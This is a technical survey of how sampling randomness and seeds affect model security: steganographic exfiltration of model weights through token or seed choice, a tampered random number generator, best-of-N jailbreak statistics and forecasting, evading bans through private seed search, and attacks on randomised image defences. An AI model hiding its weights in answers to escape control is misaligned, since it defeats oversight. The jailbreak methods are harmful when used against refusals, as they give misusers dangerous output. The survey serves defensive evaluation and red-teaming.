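Rinberg and colleagues use the fact that a seed nearly determines the text. They consider an attacker who has taken over a server and tries to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. Wherever several tokens are plausible, the attacker can choose among them to encode part of the weights.

Their defence is a second, trusted server that knows the seed and recomputes each answer. In the running example, "Sorry" and "I" would both look like honest choices to a server without the seed, but one that knows the draw was 0.4217 can tell that only "Sorry" is right. The check allows for numerical noise by estimating how likely each token is under honest sampling with that seed. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the attacker could hide data in less than 0.5% of the information sent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate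 that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. These results are also evidence against relying on noise, because an attacker with the seed and the model can replay answers just as the trusted server does.

The replay confirms that the text follows from the seed, but not that the seed was chosen honestly. Mächtle and colleagues hide a 32-bit message by using it as the seed and leaving the rest of the software unchanged. Every token of the resulting answer would pass the check. Hiding a one-terabyte model at 32 bits per answer would take about 250 billion answers, but a short password would fit into two or three. The check therefore has to assume trusted randomness, meaning seeds that the suspected server did not pick. An attacker can also control the output by replacing the random number generator itself, as You and colleagues demonstrated.

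### Recording seeds without giving them away

The trusted server has to know the seeds, but users must not be able to predict them. Safety testing creates the same conflict. Testers record seeds so that a colleague can reproduce a harmful answer or check whether a repair worked, and they need shared seeds to measure how much successful prompts overlap. The recorded seeds stay secret only while the records are private.

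The conflict is mild if the system draws a new, unrelated seed for every request, because outsiders can then learn only about past draws from published seeds that have already been used. It is serious if the system reuses the same seed, or derives each seed from the last by a simple rule such as counting upwards.

vLLM's default of 0 favours reproducibility, for attackers as well as testers. It can also mislead a tester who restarts the server between rounds. Ten rounds of 100 requests, each sent in the same order after a restart, may produce nearly the same 100 answers ten times over, which is much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent answers.

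An operator can avoid both problems by taking a new seed from the computer's random device each time the system starts and recording it in a protected log. Investigators with access to the log can still try to replay an incident, but an outside attacker would have to steal the seed or work it out from the system's outputs.

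## Do repeated attempts make a secret seed worthless?

An operator who keeps the seed in a protected log prevents outsiders from predicting the draws, but they can still retry. If every request gets fresh randomness, an attacker whose prompt succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries can keep sending it until it works.

### The same odds by another route

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is

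1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each attempt has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success, then *N* = 1,000 independent attempts give a 63.2% chance of at least one success. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, and 2,995 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one.

The seed-aware attacker with 1,000 independent prompts had the same 63.2% chance of finding a harmful output. The figures match because both attackers search 1,000 outputs, each harmful with probability 0.1%. The seed-aware attacker tries many prompts with one seed, while the attacker who keeps retrying tries one prompt with many seeds.

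The formula also gives a bound for attackers who choose each prompt after seeing the results of all earlier attempts. Suppose no prompt has more than a probability *p* of success on a fresh draw. Because every draw is fresh, the next attempt succeeds with probability at most *p*, whatever happened before. The probability that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is never more than *Np*. But *p* has to cover the best prompt anyone could find, and a tester has usually measured only a few.

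Hughes, Price and colleagues made this kind of persistence well known with *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their program made small random changes to a harmful request and resubmitted it, up to 10,000 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, eventually gave harmful answers to 78% of 159 requests, compared with 0.6% when each request was sent once, unaltered. When Hughes and colleagues reused text prompts that had already worked, only about 30% of the new answers were harmful. Many of the successes therefore depended on chance in the sampling as well as on the wording.

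### What secrecy still buys

The two attackers have the same odds of success, but the one who retries sends the provider about 1,000 requests, nearly all of which fail. A seed-aware attacker with a private copy of the model tests prompts there and sends the provider only one that works, or waits for the next seed if none does.

How much this matters depends on what failures cost the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt gets the attacker banned with probability *d*, and they carry on until they either succeed or are out. Every attempt ends in success with probability *p*, in a ban with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or in another try. The chance that success comes first is therefore

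*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

| Chance that a failure leads to a ban | Chance of success before a ban, at *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% |

Even a monitor that misses 99% of failures cuts the attacker's success rate from 100% to about 9%. An attacker who can open new accounts would then need 11 of them on average, so the protection depends on how well the provider controls accounts. A silent search avoids both the monitoring of failures and the need for new accounts, although the provider may still catch the one harmful answer it leads to.

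Repeated attempts also cost money. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, exploiting a 1-in-1,000 prompt costs a dollar on average, and exploiting a one-in-a-billion prompt costs a million dollars. An attacker who knows the seed can search privately, which can be far cheaper. If success depends only on the first token, as in the "Sure" example, the attacker runs the model once to get the token probabilities and then scans the generator's numbers for one that selects the right token. An ordinary computer can generate a billion random numbers in seconds or minutes.

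A secret seed is therefore worth a lot if the failure is rare, or if someone notices, limits or charges for repeated attempts, and very little otherwise.

### Why one average rate misleads

Testers usually attack a whole list of harmful requests and report the *attack success rate at N*, or ASR@N. This is the share of requests for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. If request *i* has success probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and there are *K* requests, the expected value is

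ASR@*N* = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

Putting the average rate, ASR@1, into the formula for a single *p* gives too high a figure when success rates vary between requests. Suppose the average over 100 requests is 1%. The formula then gives an ASR@100 of 63%, which is correct if every request has a 1% rate. But if one request always works and the other 99 never do, ASR@100 is still 1%.

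The gap is large in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results on prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

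With few samples, the obvious fix of estimating each request's own rate errs in the other direction. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% produces no successes in 100 attempts 82% of the time. A tester who then records a rate of zero will predict that the request never succeeds, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by modelling how the rates vary across requests. They assume that the *p<sub>i</sub>* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to

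*p*<sup>*α*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*β*−1</sup>.

The mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). When *α* is below 1, the density is highest near *p* = 0, so many requests almost never work.

Under this model, a request that has already survived *j* attempts fails on the next one with probability (*β* + *j*)/(*α* + *β* + *j*). The chance of surviving all *N* attempts is the product of these terms from *j* = 0 to *N* − 1. For large *N*, the product is close to

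*C N*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *C* = Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

For example, Feng and colleagues use *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The constant *C* is about 1.69, and 1,000<sup>−0.4</sup> is about 0.063, so all 1,000 attempts fail for about 11% of requests.

| Attempts | ASR@*N* in the Beta model | If every request had a 9.1% rate |
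|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | Practically 100% |

The growth slows because the easy requests succeed first. A request that has failed 100 times has, on average, a 0.4/104.4 (about 0.4%) chance of succeeding on the next attempt. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of requests that have never succeeded by a factor of 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.5. For any one request, though, the chance that every attempt fails still falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found in data on both maths problems and jailbreaks that this chance falls exponentially for each item but follows a power law when averaged across items.

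A larger *α* therefore means that risk grows faster with more attempts. (One passage in the paper by Feng and colleagues has this the wrong way round, but their formulas are clear.)

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the model, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. That makes twelve combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each, which gave them a reliable value for ASR@1000. They then pretended to have only 100 of those attempts, estimated *α* from them and extended the curve from the observed ASR@100:

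forecast ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@100)(100/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>.

The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for estimates made by putting each request's observed rate straight into the formula. The paper's introduction gives the forecasts' error as 1.25 points, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% where the true figure was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues note that their remaining errors are more often underestimates, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety claim. The Beta distribution passed their statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two.

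Their results also show that comparing attacks on a single attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text at first succeeds less often than one that uses a specially trained model to write additions to the prompt. By 15 attempts the random attack is ahead, and at 1,000 it succeeds on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained one, according to the same judge. The fitted curves suggest that this is because the trained attack (*α* = 0.16) tends to work either very often or hardly at all on a given request, so retrying adds little, while the random one (*α* = 0.37) has a modest chance on more requests.

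### Does the power law hold?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no fixed exponent is right. In a test with 400 requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. A forecaster who fits a fixed exponent to the early attempts will then overestimate how many requests survive the later ones.

Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely resistant requests. Fitted on up to 100 variations of each request and used to predict the number of survivors after 10,000, it was off by a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models, while the Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is evidence against using the Beta model far beyond the data, at least for this attack. However, Biroli did most of the tests by adding noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt,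 whereas Feng and colleagues used attacks that work through ordinary text and went up to 1,000 attempts.

Under either model, a few hundred failed attempts can't establish that a request will never work. A hundred failures in a row are compatible with both *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.1%, but over 10,000 attempts a request with *p* = 0.1% will almost certainly succeed at least once. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share *π* of requests is unbreakable, so ASR@*N* levels off at 1 − *π*.

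Mistakes by the judge also accumulate with *N*. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, even a perfectly safe model will have an apparent ASR@1000 of 63%. Biroli had people check a sample of answers from one Qwen model and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The exponent rose with both judges, so false alarms probably don't explain the whole effect. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating requests unchanged appeared to work for 100% of them when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a judge that assessed the content and 42% in an informal manual review.

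### Combining retries with a search for better prompts

An attacker can use a computing budget to improve a prompt or to draw more answers from it. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) examines which use is better. Many automated attacks improve a prompt over hundreds of steps and then check a single answer, usually the greedy one.

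Beyer and colleagues ran five such attacks on 100 harmful requests against four open models. They kept the prompts from every step and drew many random answers to each, so they could later compare ways of dividing computing power between improving the prompt and drawing answers. One step of improvement took as much computing power as drawing between 35 and 392 answers, depending on the attack. Adding random draws raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computing power, and matched the original success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computing power.

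The order of the models changed too. The figures below are for the same attack after 250 steps.

| Model | Success with 1 answer | Success with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, with extra safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, with the "circuit breakers" defence | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when the tester draws one answer, but less safe when the tester draws 50. With the same increase, the Llama 2 variant goes from almost secure to failing on half the requests.

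Most of the attacks did little to improve their prompts over time. Only one improved them consistently, mainly by making refusals rarer, without making compliant answers more harmful. Some attacks that looked like clever searches may therefore owe much of their success to retrying. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger ones. The attackers in these experiments sometimes used the model's internals, but none needed to know a seed.

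It also matters whether an attempt reuses a prompt or varies it. Resending a prompt gives a new draw with the same *p*, which may be tiny, while varying it also changes *p*. In Biroli's model, the two are about equally useful until redrawing the same prompt starts to have diminishing returns. From the fitted values, this happens after about 2 redraws for Llama-3.1-8B and about 15 for Gemma-2-9B.

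### Forecasting failures across many users

A provider also has to think about many people who each ask something different once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a harmful output its "elicitation probability". If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*, the chance of at least one harmful output is

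1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 90,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each, it is about 59%.

A small test may miss the worst queries, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They transform each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*). On this scale, extreme values often fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend that line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

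The forecasting method was tested on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computing power, most of the tests used the calculated probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampled answers. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

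A factor of ten is a wide margin for a bound, but it is much better than reporting zero because the test produced no failures. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and such attackers would reach the dangerous queries faster than random users do.

### When attempts are not independent

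All these calculations depend on how one attempt relates to the next. An exact version of the formula, which doesn't assume independence, is

1 − (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *h<sub>N</sub>*),

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that attempt *t* succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. With a fixed prompt and fresh randomness, every *h<sub>t</sub>* equals *p*. Several common features of real systems change that.

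**Repeated answers.** If a server stores its answers and returns the stored one for every identical request, then *h*<sub>2</sub> and all later values are zero. The same happens, apart from numerical noise, if every request uses the same seed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report finding this fault in their own tests in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so they had repeated one attempt 100 times. They reran the experiments with random sampling and now recommend checking how many of the *N* answers are distinct.

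A fixed secret seed is still not a good defence, because the attacker can vary the prompt without knowing the seed. If they try 1,000 independent prompts on that seed, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63.2%.

Some defences ask the model to judge a request and answer it in the same response, so each retry gets a new judgement as well as a new answer. Zhang and colleagues tested one that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, yet 12 of 100 requests got through within 100 attempts. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts but let 10 requests through, presumably because its misses fell repeatedly on the same few requests. An attacker gains nothing by resending an identical prompt to a classifier that gives the same verdict every time.

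After a ban, *h<sub>t</sub>* drops to zero until the attacker finds another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer who bans accounts, reports offenders to the police and retrains the system on jailbreaks that monitors or outsiders have found. Retraining lowers *h<sub>t</sub>* for everyone who uses a similar prompt, but only if somebody notices the attack, and an attacker who searches silently gives the developer far less to notice.

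Attackers may also learn from refusals which wordings come close. In that case, *h<sub>t</sub>* rises over time, and a forecast based on early attempts will be too low.

A count of attempts can't capture all of this, because 1,000 requests sent from one account in an hour count the same as 1,000 spread over many accounts and months. The example safety case therefore has a red team attack the system with safeguards in place, and plots how many harmful requests each member completes against the time they spent. Time spent finding new accounts or replacing patched prompts then counts toward the effort the attack takes.

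## What happened when attackers were given the random draws?

In theory, learning the seed can give an attacker no advantage or guarantee success. Researchers have measured its effect on image classifiers by attacking the same system with the random draws hidden and then disclosed. In the clearest of these experiments, disclosing the draws reduced the share of attacked pictures that the system still classified correctly from 47% to 17%.

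### Noise as a defence

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. An attacker can often make it give the wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would see no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly under attack.

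Attackers who have a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. They change the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error most, recalculate the gradient and repeat. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier that correctly labelled about 95% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones.

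Some defences add random noise to disrupt this process. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Diffusion purification adds noise to a single copy and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. In most versions, each cleaning step also adds a little new noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture.

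The noise changes the gradient from one run to the next, so a step that works against one draw may do nothing against another. The attacker's standard response is to run the defence many times with their own draws, calculate a gradient each time and follow the average. This suits an attacker who doesn't know the seed, because it doesn't require knowing which draws the target will use.

### Disclosing the noise in stages

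Liu and colleagues tested diffusion purification against attackers who had the full model and knew none of the noise, one part of it, or all of it. The researchers disclosed the sampled values themselves, which an attacker could compute from the seed.

| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy | Pictures still correct, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.3% | 484 |
| The initial noise | 45.4% | 465 |
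| The noise added during cleaning | 35.3% | 361 |
| All the noise | 16.8% | 172 |

With no attack, the system was right about 85.9% of the pictures.

The defence's robustness fell by 1.9 percentage points when the attacker knew the initial noise, by 12.0 when the attacker knew the cleaning noise, and by 30.5 when the attacker knew both, which is more than twice the sum of the separate drops. As long as some of the noise is unknown, the attacker can't predict the cleaned picture and has to average over the possibilities. A version of the defence that adds noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A tester who discloses only some of a system's draws could therefore wrongly conclude that keeping them secret hardly matters.

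When the noise was hidden, the attacker took 20 steps and averaged each over ten draws, and the weakness of that attack might explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also ran a longer attack, with 200 steps averaged over 20 draws each, and robust accuracy was still 41.0%. The longer attack takes 4,000 gradient calculations per picture, while an attacker who knows the noise has nothing to average and needs only 20 calculations for 20 steps.

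They also tried an attacker who knew that the noise would be one of 128 sets but not which one, and so lacked only 7 bits of information. A one-step attack averaged over all 128 sets still raised the classifier's error less than one aimed at the right set. The test was small, with 128 pictures and a simple attack, but it suggests that the attacker gains from knowing the actual draw and not just the list of possible draws.

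### Why the wrong seed is little help

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) ran a similar comparison with an extra condition. They fixed the noise for each picture and prepared the attack with either the same noise or noise from a different seed.

| Draws used to prepare the attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from a different seed | 77.4% | 66.3% |
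| Random, without averaging | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Random, with averaging | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| The same as in the test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Liu and Wei allowed smaller changes and used only 200 pictures. Exact gradients would have required too much computation, so these attacks are weaker than they could be.

In the first and last rows the defence uses fixed noise, yet robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 77.4% in one case and 23.7% in the other. Fixing the noise therefore did little harm by itself. The damage came from letting the attacker prepare with the right noise. (An attacker who didn't know the seed would do better to average than to guess one, so 59.3% is the fairer comparison.)

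The right noise matters so much because each draw gives the defence a different weak spot. Liu and Wei found that changing the noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned picture as changing the input within a range comparable to the attacker's limits. They also compared the attacks' directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Attacks prepared for two different seeds had an average similarity of 0.08. An averaged attack had a similarity of 0.17 to the one prepared with the right noise, so only about a sixth of its length pointed in the most damaging direction.

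Their geometric model explains why a sixth is often not enough. The damaging directions around each picture form a cap on a sphere, centred on the best attack, so a change works only if it points close enough to the centre. Liu and Wei tested this on the undefended classifier by gradually turning a harmless random change towards the best attack. As the model predicts, accuracy usually dropped abruptly rather than steadily.

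In terms of the earlier example with a thousand prompts, attacks on purification overlap little, because a change that works on one seed usually fails on another. An attacker who knows the seed can therefore choose from many changes that would probably fail if the seed were unknown.

Liu and Wei call the 23.7% "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, which hides the direction of attack without removing the weakness. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the randomness does improve robustness. Their description seems fairer if the attacker gets one try and can't learn the draws, because an attack that needs the draws isn't available. But the 59.3% is the result of only one averaged attack. None of the hidden-draw attacks had a similarity above about 0.2 to the best one, and Liu and Wei expect that averaging over many more samples could get closer and do more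 damage. A better attack with known noise might also lower the 23.7%.

Some protection remains even when the attacker knows all the random draws. With the noise fixed, cleaning shrinks the differences between nearby pictures to about a quarter of their original size, so the attacker's change is much weaker when it reaches the classifier. Liu and colleagues improved this part of the defence by training the diffusion model on adversarial changes, which raised robust accuracy whether or not the attacker knew the noise. Adding more randomness instead helped against an attacker who didn't know the draws. In one system it raised robust accuracy from 56.0% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 85.3%.

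### An earlier study found a smaller effect

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took three randomised defences, made a fixed-seed version of each by resetting the seed before every prediction, and attacked both versions. If randomness were essential to the defences, the fixed versions should have been much easier to break.

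For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more noisy copies. They were also nearly identical for a defence that cleans pictures with a different kind of model. The exception was DiffPure, the best-known form of diffusion purification:

| Noise in DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh for every run | 88% |
| Alternating between two seeds | 83% |
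| One fixed seed | 67% |

The fixed version kept 76% of the original's robust accuracy, and cycling through three seeds was enough to match fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning, not the randomness. But in the later studies, the system kept only 36% to 40% of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the noise.

The strength of the attack probably explains much of the difference. The fresh-noise version scored 88% under attack, close to the 89.3% that Liu and colleagues measured for DiffPure with no attack, so the attack can hardly have worked. Liu and colleagues' own attack reduced DiffPure's score to 56.0%. According to Liu and Wei, two other re-evaluations found scores of 46.8% and 45.8%, well below the 70.6% that DiffPure's developers reported.

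Much of the problem lies in the gradients. Calculating one exactly through dozens of cleaning steps takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's developers used a method that saves memory by relying on a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions this choice because the result depends on how well the solver performs. *ADBM* (2024) and Liu and colleagues instead calculate the full gradient and recompute intermediate results as needed, which saves memory but takes longer. One strong test on 1,024 larger pictures took about seven days on eight graphics cards. Lucas and colleagues used the defences' published code, so they probably used the weaker gradients.

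Liu and colleagues also found a bug in AutoAttack, a popular collection of attack programs. In its mode for randomised defences, it accepted an altered picture as soon as that picture fooled the defence once, which could be luck. When they changed the program to test each candidate 20 times and keep the most reliable one, the measured robust accuracy of one defence fell from 57.8% to 46.9%. Lucas and colleagues took their attack on DiffPure from the same collection, so the bug may have inflated their 88% too.

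The studies may also have disclosed different amounts of the noise to the attacker. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the standard version also adds noise during cleaning. Resetting the seed may have fixed both sources of noise. If it fixed only the initial noise, their test resembles the second row of Liu and colleagues' table, where disclosure made little difference.

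The results for alternating seeds call for similar caution. A cycle of two or three seeds is completely predictable, so an attacker who tracked the cycle would know which noise came next, but a standard attack program doesn't track it. The 83% therefore shows that a little variation disrupts this program, not that two seeds are nearly as good as fresh noise.

Knowing the random draws adds little to an attack on randomised smoothing, because the defence averages over many of them. With 100 noisy copies in the vote, one set of noise gives almost the same result as another, so the best attack on one seed is close to the best attack on all of them. Diffusion purification normally relies on a single noisy copy, so knowing the draw helps the attacker much more.

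When Lucas and colleagues fixed the seed, they changed both the defence and the attacker's knowledge, because the attack could then prepare with the right noise. They suggested testing separately how much an attacker gains from knowing a fixed seed. Liu and Wei came close to that test when they compared the right seed with a wrong one.

### The Nag Factor

Lucas and colleagues also argue that fresh randomness helps an attacker who tries the same input again. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

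Suppose the system classifies a certain picture correctly with probability *p* = 0.9. If it draws fresh noise every time, the chance that it is right ten times in a row is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If it uses one randomly chosen, fixed seed, it gives the same answer every time, so it has a 90% chance of always being right, however often the attacker asks. In general, a fresh-noise system is right on all *N* attempts with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*, and a fixed-seed system with probability *p*, which is at least as large.

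To measure the effect, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, without adversarial changes, and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of randomised smoothing fell below that of the fixed-seed version, even with the 100 copies per vote that smoothing's inventors used. Voting makes errors rarer but doesn't prevent them. With two classes, if each noisy copy is classified correctly with probability 0.6, a vote of 101 copies is right 97.9% of the time, but the chance of 100 correct votes in a row is only about 12%.

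The inequality that Lucas and colleagues call guaranteed holds only on average over the choice of the fixed seed. With any one seed, the system gets a given picture either always right or always wrong. In the example, 10% of seeds make it fail on the first attempt and every later one, whereas with fresh noise it would have a 35% chance of getting through ten attempts without failing. Averaging over many pictures doesn't help if they all fail on the same 10% of seeds, because an operator who happens to pick one of those seeds has a system that gets every picture wrong.

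The argument also depends on the attacker resubmitting the same picture. An attacker can alter the picture instead, just as someone facing a chatbot with a fixed seed can vary the prompt. If ten altered pictures each fool the system on an independent 10% of seeds, the fixed-seed system has the same 35% chance of withstanding all ten. A picture that works will work every time, for anyone who sends it to a system with that seed. With fresh noise, the same picture would still fail nine times out of ten.

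Searching is also easier when the answers don't change. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested three attacks that use only the system's answers. Each attack finds the boundary between two classes by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly classified picture and a misclassified one. Near the boundary, a randomised system may answer the same question differently each time, which can misdirect the search. On 200 ImageNet pictures, with up to 2,000 queries each, the attacks had to make larger changes when the vote included fewer noisy copies and was therefore more random. Maho and colleagues didn't test a fixed seed, but their result suggests that an operator who adopted one would lose some protection against these attacks.

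Fresh randomness therefore helps an attacker who repeats an input that sometimes works, but hinders one who is still looking for such an input. Which effect matters more depends on how many attempts the operator allows and whether the attacker already has a promising input.

### A certificate that depends on honest noise

Randomised smoothing can do more than resist known attacks. It can also certify that no change smaller than a certain size, made by any attacker, will alter the answer. The certificate comes from the probability *p* that a noisy copy of the picture lands in the most common class. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and all the other classes together have probability 1 − *p*, then the certified radius is

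*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. Any change to the picture whose total length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is below 0.58 leaves the most common class the same.

The guarantee applies to an ideal system that uses the exact probabilities. Maho and colleagues point out that a real system takes a finite number of votes, so its answer can vary between calls. The vote of 101 copies described above has a certified radius of about 0.06, but it still gives the wrong answer to an unaltered picture 2.1% of the time, so an attacker can get an error by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

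The certificate also requires noise that the attacker can't anticipate. Lucas and colleagues note that the certificate no longer holds if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it, because the attacker then has to beat only one particular set of noisy copies. In their experiments, however, a known, fixed seed made almost no practical difference once the vote had at least five copies.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) show how the certificate fails when someone tampers with the noise. They modified PCG64, the default random number generator in the numerical library NumPy. NumPy turns each 64-bit random number into a sample from the normal distribution. Eight of the bits select a slice of the bell curve, one determines whether the sample is positive or negative, and the rest fix its position in the slice. The most effective attack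 changed only the sign bit, making the noise positive too often.

Biased noise samples only part of the region around a picture. If the nearest pictures of another class lie on the side that the noise misses, fewer noisy copies land among them. The measured *p* rises, and the certificate covers a larger radius than it should. The attacker can cause this by changing the noise distribution, without predicting any draw.

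Dahiya and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images. In the strongest version, where the noise was always positive, the certified radius grew by at least half for 28% of the images on which the honest and tampered systems agreed, and more than doubled for 18%. They cite earlier work on ImageNet in which attackers succeeded 17% of the time when they could go up to 1.5 times the true radius, and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

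The largest increase in radius was 81-fold, but this is less alarming than it sounds. With *σ* = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, no picture can receive a radius above about 0.80, so the radius without the attack must have been below 0.01. The attack therefore produced a substantial false guarantee for a picture that originally had almost none.

The strongest attack was easy to detect, and the attacks that were harder to detect were weaker. A simple count of ones and zeros detected the strongest attack in all 1,000 trials on streams of a million bits. The same test detected a milder version, which changed the sign less often, on long streams, but not reliably on streams shorter than about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for that test is 100 bits. Another mild attack, which moved some of the noise closer to zero, passed a standard check for normality on 5,000 samples. It more than doubled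 the radius for only 4% of pictures, and the largest increase was 6-fold.

Dahiya and colleagues acknowledge that access to the generator is a strong assumption, but defend it by citing Dual EC, a generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard while having a way to predict its output. Someone who can tamper with a generator could often tamper with the classifier too, but people who inspect the classifier may never check the source of its noise.

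### The missing experiment on language models

No one appears to have published an equivalent of these experiments for language models, running the same attack with the same budget against hidden and disclosed draws. The closest is an attack by You and colleagues, who tampered with the random number generator that a model's sampling software uses. Across nine sampling configurations, the software picked exactly the token they wanted 99.6% of the time, while the model's weights, the prompt and the token probabilities stayed the same. Because these attackers controlled the draws, the result shows what an attacker can do by choosing the seed but doesn't measure what one would gain by only knowing it.

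The attack leaves no detectable trace in the model or the prompt, but it may leave one in the answers, even though You et al. write that it leaves none. A trusted server that replays answers with seeds it chose, as Rinberg et al. propose, should detect that the tokens don't match.

The image results can't supply the missing number. The classifier behind the purification defence has no robustness of its own, so hidden noise provides much of the protection. A chatbot refuses harmful requests mainly because its developers trained it to, and if it refuses a prompt on every possible draw, knowing the draw doesn't help the attacker. Attackers also have less freedom with text, because they have to search through separate wordings of a prompt, whereas they can smoothly adjust thousands of pixel values in an image to suit a known draw. In text, the draw also only selects among tokens to which the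 model already assigns some probability.

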